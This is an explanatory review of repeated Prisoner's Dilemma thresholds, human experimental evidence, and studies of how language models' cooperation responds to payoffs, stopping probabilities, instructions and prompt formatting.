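Doubling the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and then subtracting 1 from each gives 5, 3, 1 and −1, which describe the same game. Axelrod's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so on this scale the two common versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in the sucker's payoff, which is 0 in Axelrod's version and −1 in the other.

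In the sequential Trust Game, expressing every amount in cents doesn't change q or m. Giving the investor 20 dollars instead of 10 adds new options if the investor can send the extra money, so it isn't just a change of scale. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs would mean giving that player money that they must keep.

The proof assumes that the player cares only about the stated payoffs and values each extra point equally. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that language models' cooperation changed with the units in their experiment. They state the first assumption explicitly for language models and add the condition that an agent's choices must not depend on how the numbers look.

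Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can change the critical δ if a player has a fixed dislike of exploiting a cooperator. Suppose the dislike is equivalent to losing 1 point. In Axelrod's matrix, the temptation is then worth 4 instead of 5, and the critical δ falls from 0.5 to one third. If the payoffs are ten times larger but the dislike is still equivalent to 1 point, the temptation is worth 49 and the critical δ is about 0.49. If the payoffs are a tenth of their original size, exploiting a cooperator is never worthwhile. A player who values the other's points at 0.6 of their own would also behave differently from a selfish one, but a change of units would not affect their behavior, because this concern grows in proportion to the payoffs.

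The units of the payoffs seem to have little effect on cooperation in these experiments. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether multiplying the payoffs by a factor or adding a constant to them helped to explain differences in cooperation between experiments. They found no significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth repeated game. They also cite an experiment by Kagel and Schley in which expressing the payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference. Much larger stakes could still matter. According to Han and colleagues, stake size affects human cooperation, though usually only modestly.

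### How well the thresholds predict human play

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested the thresholds with 266 students at New York University. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, which made six conditions. The last two columns show how often students cooperated in the first round, one for their first repeated game and the other across all games.

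| δ | R | Critical δ | Risk-dominance δ | Belief threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | None | 34% | 10% |

In the last condition, δ is below the critical value, so defecting is the best choice whatever the student expects. Cooperation there fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to about 6 per cent after 110 rounds. In the two conditions where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. In the other three conditions, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

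The distance between δ and the critical δ is a poor guide to how much people cooperate. The distance is 0.42 when R is 48 and δ is 0.5, and 0.35 when R is 40 and δ is 0.75, yet the students cooperated 39 per cent of the time in the first condition and 61 per cent in the second. Ranking the six conditions by belief threshold puts this pair in the right order, and only the conditions with thresholds of 0.72 and 0.81 in the wrong order. Ranking them by the distance between δ and the risk-dominance δ puts all six in the right order, but six conditions are too few to show that this is a better measure than the belief threshold.

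Dal Bó and Fréchette's larger survey combines 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The two measures are so closely correlated in these data (−0.92) that this survey could not reliably separate them either. The next table gives the first-round cooperation rates for the whole collection.

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
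| **δ below the critical value** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **δ at or above the critical value** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation not risk dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation risk dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation varied widely around these averages. Two groups of experiments had a δ of 0.875 and satisfied the risk-dominance condition. In one, greed and fear were each a third of the benefit from mutual cooperation, and 86 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In the other, fear was 3.5 times that benefit, and about a third did. Cooperation rates were high only where the payoffs and δ were very favourable. Nearly three quarters of the participants came from papers that one of the two researchers had co-written, although the main results also held in the other papers' data.

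The survey's estimates for the seventh game suggest that both greed and fear reduce cooperation. Increasing greed by R − P lowered first-round cooperation by about 12 percentage points, and the same increase in fear lowered it by about 8. The critical δ does not depend on fear, so it cannot account for fear's effect.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had used a set of axioms to derive a stricter threshold than the critical δ, and found that it predicted people's play well. Their 200 participants included two groups who played with the same δ of 0.75 and the same critical δ of 0.5, but with different levels of fear. In one group, fear equalled the benefit from mutual cooperation, which gives a belief threshold of one third. In the other, it was eight times that benefit, which gives a threshold of 0.8. Hardly anyone in the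 second group cooperated, although δ was well above the critical value.

Beliefs about whether other players will cooperate are a plausible explanation for these results. Across the experiments in the survey, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their partner in the previous game had done so, although they were usually now playing somebody else. They may have been updating their estimate of how many others cooperate. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, explains the threshold of Blonski and colleagues differently. He shows that a robust equilibrium exists above the threshold, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random otherwise.

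Comparing grim trigger with always defect leaves out most possible strategies, but it is a reasonable simplification when the players are people. In 15 of the 17 conditions for which the survey reports strategies, most players used always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

Raising δ increases cooperation more as people gain experience with the game. When greed and fear each equal half the benefit of mutual cooperation, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. A language model without memory between games may therefore be more comparable to a beginner than to the experienced players whom the thresholds describe best, though descriptions of the game in its training text could partly make up for its lack of experience.

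### Games with a known last round

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that the payoff changes above matter even when both players know how many rounds there are. Backward induction predicts that they shouldn't, because it predicts defection in every round for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The evidence comes from the combined data of 340 people in five earlier experiments and from a new experiment run afterwards.

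The belief threshold has a counterpart in games of known length. Over ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger earns 30 points against itself, while always defecting earns 14 against it. A player can gain 16 points by cooperating or lose 1, so the threshold is 1/17. With four rounds, it rises to 1/5. With two rounds, both strategies earn 6 points against grim trigger, so a player gains nothing by cooperating. Grim trigger is not an equilibrium strategy in these games, because a selfish player would defect in the last round, but the calculation still measures how much a player could gain by starting cooperatively.

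Embrey and colleagues found that this threshold helped explain first-round cooperation even after they accounted for the number of rounds. In their new experiment, people cooperated at similar rates in the first round of a shorter and a longer game with the same threshold. Longer games therefore seem to produce more cooperation at least partly because cooperation is worth more in them. A common alternative explanation is that people find it hard to reason backward through many rounds.

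With experience, people learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on, and that round gradually moved earlier, as backward induction predicts. This shift was hidden in some experiments because beginners often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, and early defections became rarer as they stopped doing so. Average cooperation therefore increased with experience in games of more than eight rounds and decreased in games of fewer than eight. In simulations of much longer learning, cooperation continued to decline, but so slowly under favourable payoffs that a noticeable amount could remain after a great deal of practice.

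## Do language models change their play when the incentives change?

The thresholds imply that a selfish player should cooperate less when greed or fear grows or when the game is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested both predictions on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the payoffs, the stopping probability and what they told the models about the last round. In other tests they kept the game the same and added one sentence of instruction. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

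### The five baseline strategies

The baseline test used Axelrod's payoffs, and the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". The table gives each model's cooperative answers out of fifty in the five situations that define a memory-one strategy. The last column comes from a separate test whose prompt described a single game with no further interaction.

| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Single game |
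|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 50 |

Claude played Forgiver and GPT-4o played grim trigger. Gemini came closest to win-stay lose-shift, although it returned to cooperation after mutual defection in fewer than half of the trials. GPT-5 fell between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver. Llama played a version of generous tit-for-tat, which is like tit-for-tat but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

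Removing all later rounds is the largest change of incentives in the study, because it makes defection the dominant action. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 opened with cooperation in every trial of the repeated game but defected in every trial of the single game. The number of trials in which Gemini opened with cooperation fell from 41 to 8, while Llama cooperated in all fifty trials of both games. Four of the five models therefore distinguish a single game from a repeated one, but this result doesn't show whether they respond to smaller changes in incentives.

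Fifty identical answers from a model are weaker evidence than the same choice by fifty people. The researchers chose settings that make a model's replies nearly deterministic, so a count of 50 mostly shows that the model answers one prompt consistently. A slightly different prompt can change the answer. When the prompt described only the last round, in which Claude had exploited the other agent, Claude cooperated in all fifty trials. It defected in all fifty when the prompt also described the round before, in which both players had cooperated, so the label "forgiver" describes Claude's answers to prompts with one round of history.

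The baseline strategies also differ in how well they protect a player. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. In an endless game this averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game can end, the defector does better because the 5 comes first. The defector's expected total, (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²), exceeds the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperation for every δ below 1. Pal and colleagues found that all five baseline strategies are best replies to themselves in an endless game, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama still are when the expected length is 100 rounds. The other three are only slightly vulnerable at that length, since no more than about 2 per cent of a million randomly drawn memory-one opponents could profit from the weakness.

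### Changing the payoffs

The payoff test uses T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, for every whole x from 0 to 10. As x rises, greed, fear and the critical δ (x/10) all increase, and the benefit of mutual cooperation falls from 10 to 0. Because these all change together, the test cannot identify their separate effects on the models' play.

The prompt also gives no continuation probability, so the test can show whether a model's cooperation changes in the right direction as x changes, but not whether the model cooperates at the right values of x. At x = 9, for example, selfish players can sustain cooperation if they expect at least ten rounds, but it is unclear whether "several rounds" means that many.

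The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for x from 1 to 9. At x = 0, a player's choice has no effect on their own payoff. At x = 10, mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation, so cooperating just transfers 10 points to the other player.

The table shows the situations in which the models' answers changed most, again as cooperative answers out of fifty.

| Model and situation | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 9 | x = 10 |
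|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, after DD** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Gemini, round 1** | 46 | 50 | 40 | 28 | 5 | 14 |
| **Gemini, after DD** | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o, after DD** | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5, round 1** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 8 |
| **GPT-5, after DC** | 32 | 25 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| **GPT-5, after DD** | 49 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| **Llama, after CD** | 43 | 30 | 5 | 18 | 17 | 47 |
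| **Llama, after DD** | 48 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 19 | 13 |

Gemini and GPT-5 adapted over most of the range of x, with a few small reversals. Almost all of GPT-4o's change came between x = 1 and x = 2, where its count of cooperative answers after mutual defection fell from 47 to 5. From x = 2 onward, it played very close to grim trigger. Claude gave the same answers at every x from 0 to 9. At x = 10 it stopped cooperating after mutual defection, which changed its strategy from Forgiver to tit-for-tat.

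Llama sometimes moved against the incentives. Its willingness to cooperate after being exploited fell from 43 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 5, then rose to 22 at x = 8 and 47 at x = 10. At x = 10, forgiving an exploiter lowers a player's payoff the most, and mutual cooperation yields nothing.

An opponent who noticed that Claude's strategy stays the same when the payoffs change could exploit it. A player who always defects against Forgiver alternately earns 10 + x and x, an average of 5 + x, which exceeds the 10 from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5. In an endless game at that x, 89 per cent of the random opponents earned more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself, compared with none at x = 5.

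Most of these changes would not show up if each model played a copy of itself. Every model except Gemini opened with cooperation in at least 48 of 50 trials at each x from 1 to 9, and all five almost always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. Two copies of Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Llama would therefore cooperate nearly all the time whatever the payoffs, and judging by their cooperation rate, none of them would appear to respond to incentives. Human players, by contrast, do adjust their first move. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, both greed and fear lowered cooperation in the first round.

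With Gemini, self-play would instead exaggerate the response to x. From x = 4 upwards, Gemini almost never cooperated after any outcome except mutual cooperation, so two copies would go on cooperating only if both cooperated in the first round. At x = 4 it cooperated in the first round in 37 of 50 trials, so the chance that both copies would do so is 0.74², or 55 per cent. At x = 9 the chance is 1 per cent.

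GPT-5 opened with cooperation in nearly all fifty trials as the critical δ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The count then fell from 48 to 8 at x = 10, where mutual cooperation no longer gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. This suggests that GPT-5 may open with cooperation whenever both players can gain from it, however small the gain. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all fifty trials at x = 10.

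### Changing the chance of another round

Pal and colleagues then returned to Axelrod's payoffs and added a sentence to the prompt giving the probability that the game would end after each round. They used probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which correspond to average lengths of 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds. When the probability of ending is 0.5, δ only just reaches its critical value, which is also 0.5.

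Claude played Forgiver and Llama played grim trigger at all four stopping probabilities, with no more than two answers out of fifty differing in any situation. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation but became less forgiving as the stopping probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5. The number of trials in which it cooperated fell from 43 to 9 after it had exploited the other agent, and from 50 to 32 after mutual defection. Gemini was the only model that became clearly less willing to start cooperating. It opened with cooperation in 49 trials at 0.01, but for 0.5 one table in the supplement gives 10 trials and another implies 23. The tables also disagree about how often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection, though neither shows a steady decline.

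For two models, mentioning a stopping probability mattered more than its value. In the baseline test, Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 trials after exploiting the other agent, but it never did so when the prompt included a stopping probability, even one as low as 0.01. GPT-4o instead became more cooperative after mutual defection, going from no cooperation in the baseline test to cooperating in at least 17 of 50 trials at 0.01. At that probability, a game lasts 100 rounds on average, which gives a player about the same incentives as an open-ended game, so the models were probably reacting to the wording.

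GPT-4 seems to have reacted even more strongly. According to Pal and colleagues, the 2025 version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave a stopping probability, however small. None of the five later models did this.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the stopping probability in tournaments rather than in single questions. Most of their tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in each of five phases. Between phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and the weakest lost them. The prompt gave the models Axelrod's payoffs, the stopping probability, up to twenty past moves and the goal of maximising their total score. The models had to write a short rationale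 before each move. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Stopping probability | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

At a stopping probability of 75 per cent, δ is below the critical value, so always defecting is best for a selfish player. Gemini almost always defected, and its numbers grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

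Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play in this tournament as a collapse into unconditional cooperation. The short matches are a simpler explanation for the rise from 87 to 96 per cent. Matches averaged 1.3 rounds, so most moves were opening moves, made before anyone had defected. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to cooperate on these opening moves. On the few occasions when an opponent exploited it and the match continued, it defected about five times out of six.

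The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies spread or died out. Chance is still unlikely to explain a drop from 77 to 2 per cent, and Pal and colleagues found a similar pattern in different models from the same two companies. In both studies, the Gemini model became less willing to start cooperating as the game got shorter, while the GPT-4o model did not.

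The rationales suggest that GPT-4o mini noticed the 75 per cent chance that the match would end. In one, it mentioned this chance but chose to cooperate because doing so could build trust if the game went on. Two other language models classified a tenth of the nearly 32,000 rationales and agreed that 94 per cent of those from Gemini's models and 76 per cent of those from OpenAI's referred to the length of the game.

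### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play ten-round games, one for each of the fifteen possible pairings, including each model with itself. When the prompt described a game of at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it described a game of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its five games, after cooperating in the first nine. The other four models still cooperated throughout, and GPT-5 beat each of them by 32 points to 27.

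Claude and GPT-4o defected in all fifty trials of the single game, and Gemini defected in 42. None of them defected in round 10 of the repeated game, although no round follows it either. The models may not have identified the two situations as alike, or nine rounds of cooperation may have made them less likely to defect, as they would a player who dislikes betraying a loyal partner. One game per pairing is too little data to distinguish between these explanations.

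GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the last round. This does not necessarily mean it failed to think further ahead, because defecting only in the last round is the best plan for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate until provoked. Against a grim trigger player, defecting in round 9 earns 5 points and then 1, for a total of 6, while waiting until round 10 earns 3 and then 5, for a total of 8. The experienced people in the experiments that Embrey and colleagues analysed also tended to cooperate until a late round and defect from then on.

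GPT-4 played less patiently in 2023, refusing to forgive a single defection in the ten-round games of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. The prompts apparently stated the number of rounds. GPT-4 still refused when the researchers reordered the options, renamed them, or described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

Information about the opponent did change GPT-4's play. When the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most against such an opponent. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3. This was reasonable, because a defection that may be a mistake is weaker evidence of a hostile opponent.

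### One sentence compared with nine payoff matrices

Pal and colleagues tested nine short instructions, each inserted into the baseline prompt, while keeping the payoffs and the opponent the same. Four encouraged competition, four encouraged consideration for the other agent, and one was "Play like a pro."

The most revealing instruction is "Maximize your own number of points", because it adds little to a prompt that already defines the reward as total points. With it, Claude went from cooperating in four of the five situations to defecting in all fifty trials of every situation. GPT-4o and Gemini also opened with defection in every trial, while GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation.

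The next table compares three of these sentences with the payoff test. The first column compares x = 1 with x = 9, and the others compare the baseline prompt with the same prompt plus one sentence. Each entry is the absolute difference between the two counts of cooperative answers, summed over the five situations. The largest possible total is 250.

| Model | x from 1 to 9 | "Maximize your own number of points." | "Try to get more points than the other agent." | "Play like a pro." |
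|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 | 200 | 200 | 45 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 77 | 101 | 113 | 14 |
| **GPT-4o** | 49 | 85 | 100 | 7 |
| **GPT-5** | 48 | 23 | 175 | 10 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 71 | 90 | 89 | 90 |

For every model, at least one sentence added to the prompt changed its answers more than varying the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs did, even though the payoffs moved the critical δ from 0.1 to 0.9. For four of the five models, a sentence restating the existing goal had this effect. GPT-5 responded more to the payoffs than to the restated goal, but it defected almost every time when instructed to outscore the other agent.

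Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. Outscoring an opponent is a different goal from getting a high total, so defecting is a sensible response to "Try to get more points than the other agent", which states a new incentive in words. "Maximize your own number of points" leaves the incentive unchanged, but the models may have needed an explicit goal, because they were all instructed to "Follow specified goals" and the baseline prompt describes a reward without telling them to pursue it.

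When told to maximise their points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o adopted strategies that scored poorly. The researchers calculated how the five models' strategies from each test would score against one another and against themselves in games averaging 100 rounds. Claude's strategy averaged almost 3 points a round under the baseline prompt, but only 1.36 with the added instruction, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o now always began by defecting. Llama scored highest under that instruction, with 1.79, because it still cooperated with GPT-5 and with its own copy. The instruction seems to have prompted the other three models to play a long repeated game as if it were a single round, in which defecting is the best choice.

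Considerate instructions moved play toward cooperation just as easily. When told "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in all fifty trials after the other agent had exploited them. Neither had ever done so before. The instruction rules out exploiting others, but the two models also stopped defending themselves. "Be a saint" had the same effect on every model except Llama, which continued to retaliate.

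The payoff test used only the neutral prompt, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have responded to x if it had also been given an explicit goal. A model may appear indifferent to the payoffs because of what the rest of the prompt says or omits.

### When the choice shifts during reasoning

In Pal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most consistently to both the payoffs and the stopping probability. Both models reason before they answer, and GPT-5 was set to high reasoning effort, while the other models had to reply immediately with a single letter. Reasoning may therefore help a model take incentives into account, but it is not sufficient, since GPT-4o mini wrote a rationale before every move and still opened with cooperation in a game that was about to end.

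*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows a model's choice through its reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. The model was a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, small by current standards. It played 250 games against five fixed strategies, always with Axelrod's payoffs and a stated 70 per cent chance of another round. The researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked, in multiple-choice form, which strategy the opponent was using and what the model would play. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

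In round 14 of one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model repeated the prompt in the first ten sentences of its reasoning. Around the eleventh sentence, it noted that the opponent had nearly always cooperated, and the probability it gave to the opponent's actual strategy began to rise. It checked the history several more times and settled on that strategy around sentence 34. Within about five more sentences, its leaning switched sharply to defection, which is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator.

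The other games followed a similar order. The table shows the median point in the reasoning at which the model's view of its opponent stopped changing, and how likely the model was to defect before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | View settles at | Defects, before reasoning | Defects, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 29% | 34% | 94% |
| **Always cooperate** | 40% | 27% | 83% |
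| **Random** | 67% | 32% | 87% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 88% | 29% | 65% |

The model's choice settled only at a median of 98 per cent of the way through its reasoning. Changes in its view of its opponent also predicted later changes in its choice better than the reverse. This is evidence that the reasoning helps determine the choice, though a third factor could drive both the view and the choice. Because the payoffs never changed, the experiment cannot show whether a larger temptation payoff would make the model shift towards defection earlier.

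Reasoning made defection more likely against all four opponents in the table, including tit-for-tat, the only one against which cooperation is the best reply. The model would have cooperated with tit-for-tat 71 per cent of the time before reasoning, but did so 35 per cent of the time afterwards. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an average of 10 points. If both players have just defected, returning to cooperation for good earns an average of 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

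The model often identified tit-for-tat correctly and then switched to a wrong answer. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where its final identification of this opponent was wrong, it had identified it correctly earlier. In one such round, its reasoning confidently identified tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, where it returned to a round in which the model had defected. Eight sentences later, it had dropped that answer and was leaning towards defection. The problem grew as games went on, because each defection by the model drew another from tit-for-tat, and the resulting run of mutual defection looked increasingly like play against an opponent that always defects.

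## How much of the behaviour comes from the wording around the matrix?

The payoffs take up only a few lines of a typical prompt. The rest describes who the model is, what situation it is in, what it should aim for and what has happened so far. Researchers can rewrite this text without changing the payoffs, the opponent or the number of rounds. Pal and colleagues tested nine added instructions and found that models react to such changes, which a player who cared only about the stated payoffs would not do. Other studies vary the formatting, the story or the character that the model plays.

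### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tests changes that look too small to matter. Its games last ten rounds and use Axelrod's payoffs, with 30 runs per condition. The main comparison is between three formats of the same persona, a short description of the player the model should be. The researchers wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. The player described wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit, adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage and stays competitive.

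Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98 per cent of the time with the prose persona and 23 per cent with the list. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of each model played with another format instead of the prose.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | −75 | −1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −78 | −14 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | −36 | −36 |
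| **DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | −8 |

The formats may differ slightly in meaning. The persona contains two aims that can conflict, a high total and an advantage over the opponent. The prose puts the high total first and mentions competitiveness at the end, while the list gives each its own bullet. The table uses the same phrases as the list, but labels the payoff "Goal" and competitiveness "Style". GPT-5.2 and Claude may have cooperated less when given the list because it made competing look as important as scoring. This explanation does not fit Gemini, whose cooperation fell equally with the list and the table.

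Changing the description of the game had smaller effects. The standard instructions name the Prisoner's Dilemma and offer the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 percentage points more often with it. A third version calls cooperation safer and defection riskier, although defecting always earns at least 1 point and cooperating can earn nothing. For the other three models, cooperation rates differed by at most 9 percentage points between descriptions.

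The researchers also showed the history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The presentation clearly affected only GPT-5.2, by at most 6 points. Gemini's largest difference was 14 points, but its play varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

### When two models play each other

A change of wording might matter more when both players are models, because each reacts to the other's moves. To measure this, the researchers first had each model play their four fixed programs, including tit-for-tat. For each program, they took the absolute difference in the model's cooperation rate between two wordings, then averaged the four results. They then calculated the same difference for two copies of the model playing each other. If the wording makes a larger difference when the copies play each other, interaction amplifies its effect, and if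 it makes a smaller difference, interaction dampens it.

| Persona change | Model | Fixed opponents | Two copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prose to list** | GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | +48 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | +46 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| **Prose to table** | GPT-5.2 | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 |
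| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 8 | +2 |

All the gaps except the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. Amplification makes sense because if a wording makes one copy slightly more likely to defect, the other copy retaliates, and the game can get stuck in mutual defection.

The opposite happened with GPT-5.2 and the table persona. The new format changed the model's cooperation against the fixed programs by an average of 59 points. But two copies playing each other cooperated almost all the time with either format, so they rarely reached a situation where the difference could appear. A researcher who tested only two copies would have concluded that the format made little difference.

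The gap reflects more than interaction, because both players receive the new wording when two copies play, but only one does in a game against a program. Three of the four programs also ignore the model's moves. Changing the persona of just one copy would show how much of the amplification comes from the players' reactions to each other.

### Four games and five stories

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the effects of the payoffs and the story on the models' behaviour. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four single-round games, all using the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2.

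| Game | T, R, P, S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 10, 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Snowdrift** | 10, 5, 2, 3 | 5 | −1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5, 10, 3, 2 | −5 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's Delight** | 5, 10, 2, 3 | −5 | −1 |

Cooperation is the dominant action in Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on what the other player does. Each game came with five stories: a diplomatic summit, a meeting of two chief executives, two companies deciding on environmental policy, two colleagues competing for promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. Each model answered every combination of game and story 300 times.

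The researchers then measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices when it left out a particular game or story. For GPT-3.5, a story mattered about three times as much as a game on average. For GPT-4 it was the other way round, and for Llama 2 the games mattered slightly more.

In most stories, GPT-4 cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. Lorè and Heydari conclude that it sorted the games into two classes and missed finer differences. But it may simply have reacted to the larger difference in payoffs. Greed differs by 10 points between the two classes, while within each class only fear differs, by 2 points.

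The exception was the friendship story, in which GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. But this story also changed the goal. The executives were to maximise their firms' profit, while the friends were to choose what was best for their friendship and their values. GPT-4 may have cooperated because of the new goal rather than the friendly setting. In the Butterfly Effect experiments, every description of the game kept the goal of maximising points, and the descriptions had much less influence. The models and games differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

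### Altruists, traders and politicians

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could act like a character described to it. The model played six rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. Its partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat with a first move of either cooperation or defection. The characters ranged from a selfless philanthropist to a ruthless equities trader, and a control group had a neutral character or none.

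| Type of role | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 67% |
| **Cooperative** | 62% |
| **Control** | 56% |
| **Selfish** | 41% |
| **Competitive** | 34% |

The order makes sense, but the altruist still defected in a third of rounds, which is a lot for an altruist, possibly because every prompt, including the philanthropist's, also gave the aim of earning as much money as possible. Cooperation also depended on the model version. In the newest of the three that the researchers tested, altruistic players cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner, while in the older two they cooperated less with uncooperative partners.

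Phelps and Russell wrote three versions of each type of role and randomly varied the action labels, the order of the options, upper and lower case, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain its choice. Among the resulting 450 prompts, those with the same type of role still led to very different play. If a typical prompt for one type of role produces cooperation half the time, a prompt one standard deviation more cooperative would produce it 73 per cent of the time, according to their regression. Replacing a control role with a competitive one would lower a rate of 50 per cent to about 31 per cent against a tit-for-tat partner that opens with defection. The incidental details therefore mattered about as much as the type of role.

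The role also affected how often GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid answer. The researchers excluded games where this happened, which removed about 15 per cent of the games in the control group but only 4 per cent of those with a cooperative role.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write entire strategies for 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. The models produced aggressive, cooperative and neutral plans. GPT-4o then turned each plan into code, which the researchers could inspect before any game began.

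With the basic prompt, neutral and cooperative strategies played almost identically, cooperating with each other in at least 98 per cent of rounds. Aggressive strategies cooperated in 15 to 30 per cent of rounds, depending on the model and the opponent. The researchers suggest that the models either cannot distinguish "neutral" from "cooperative" in this game or tend to cooperate unless told otherwise.

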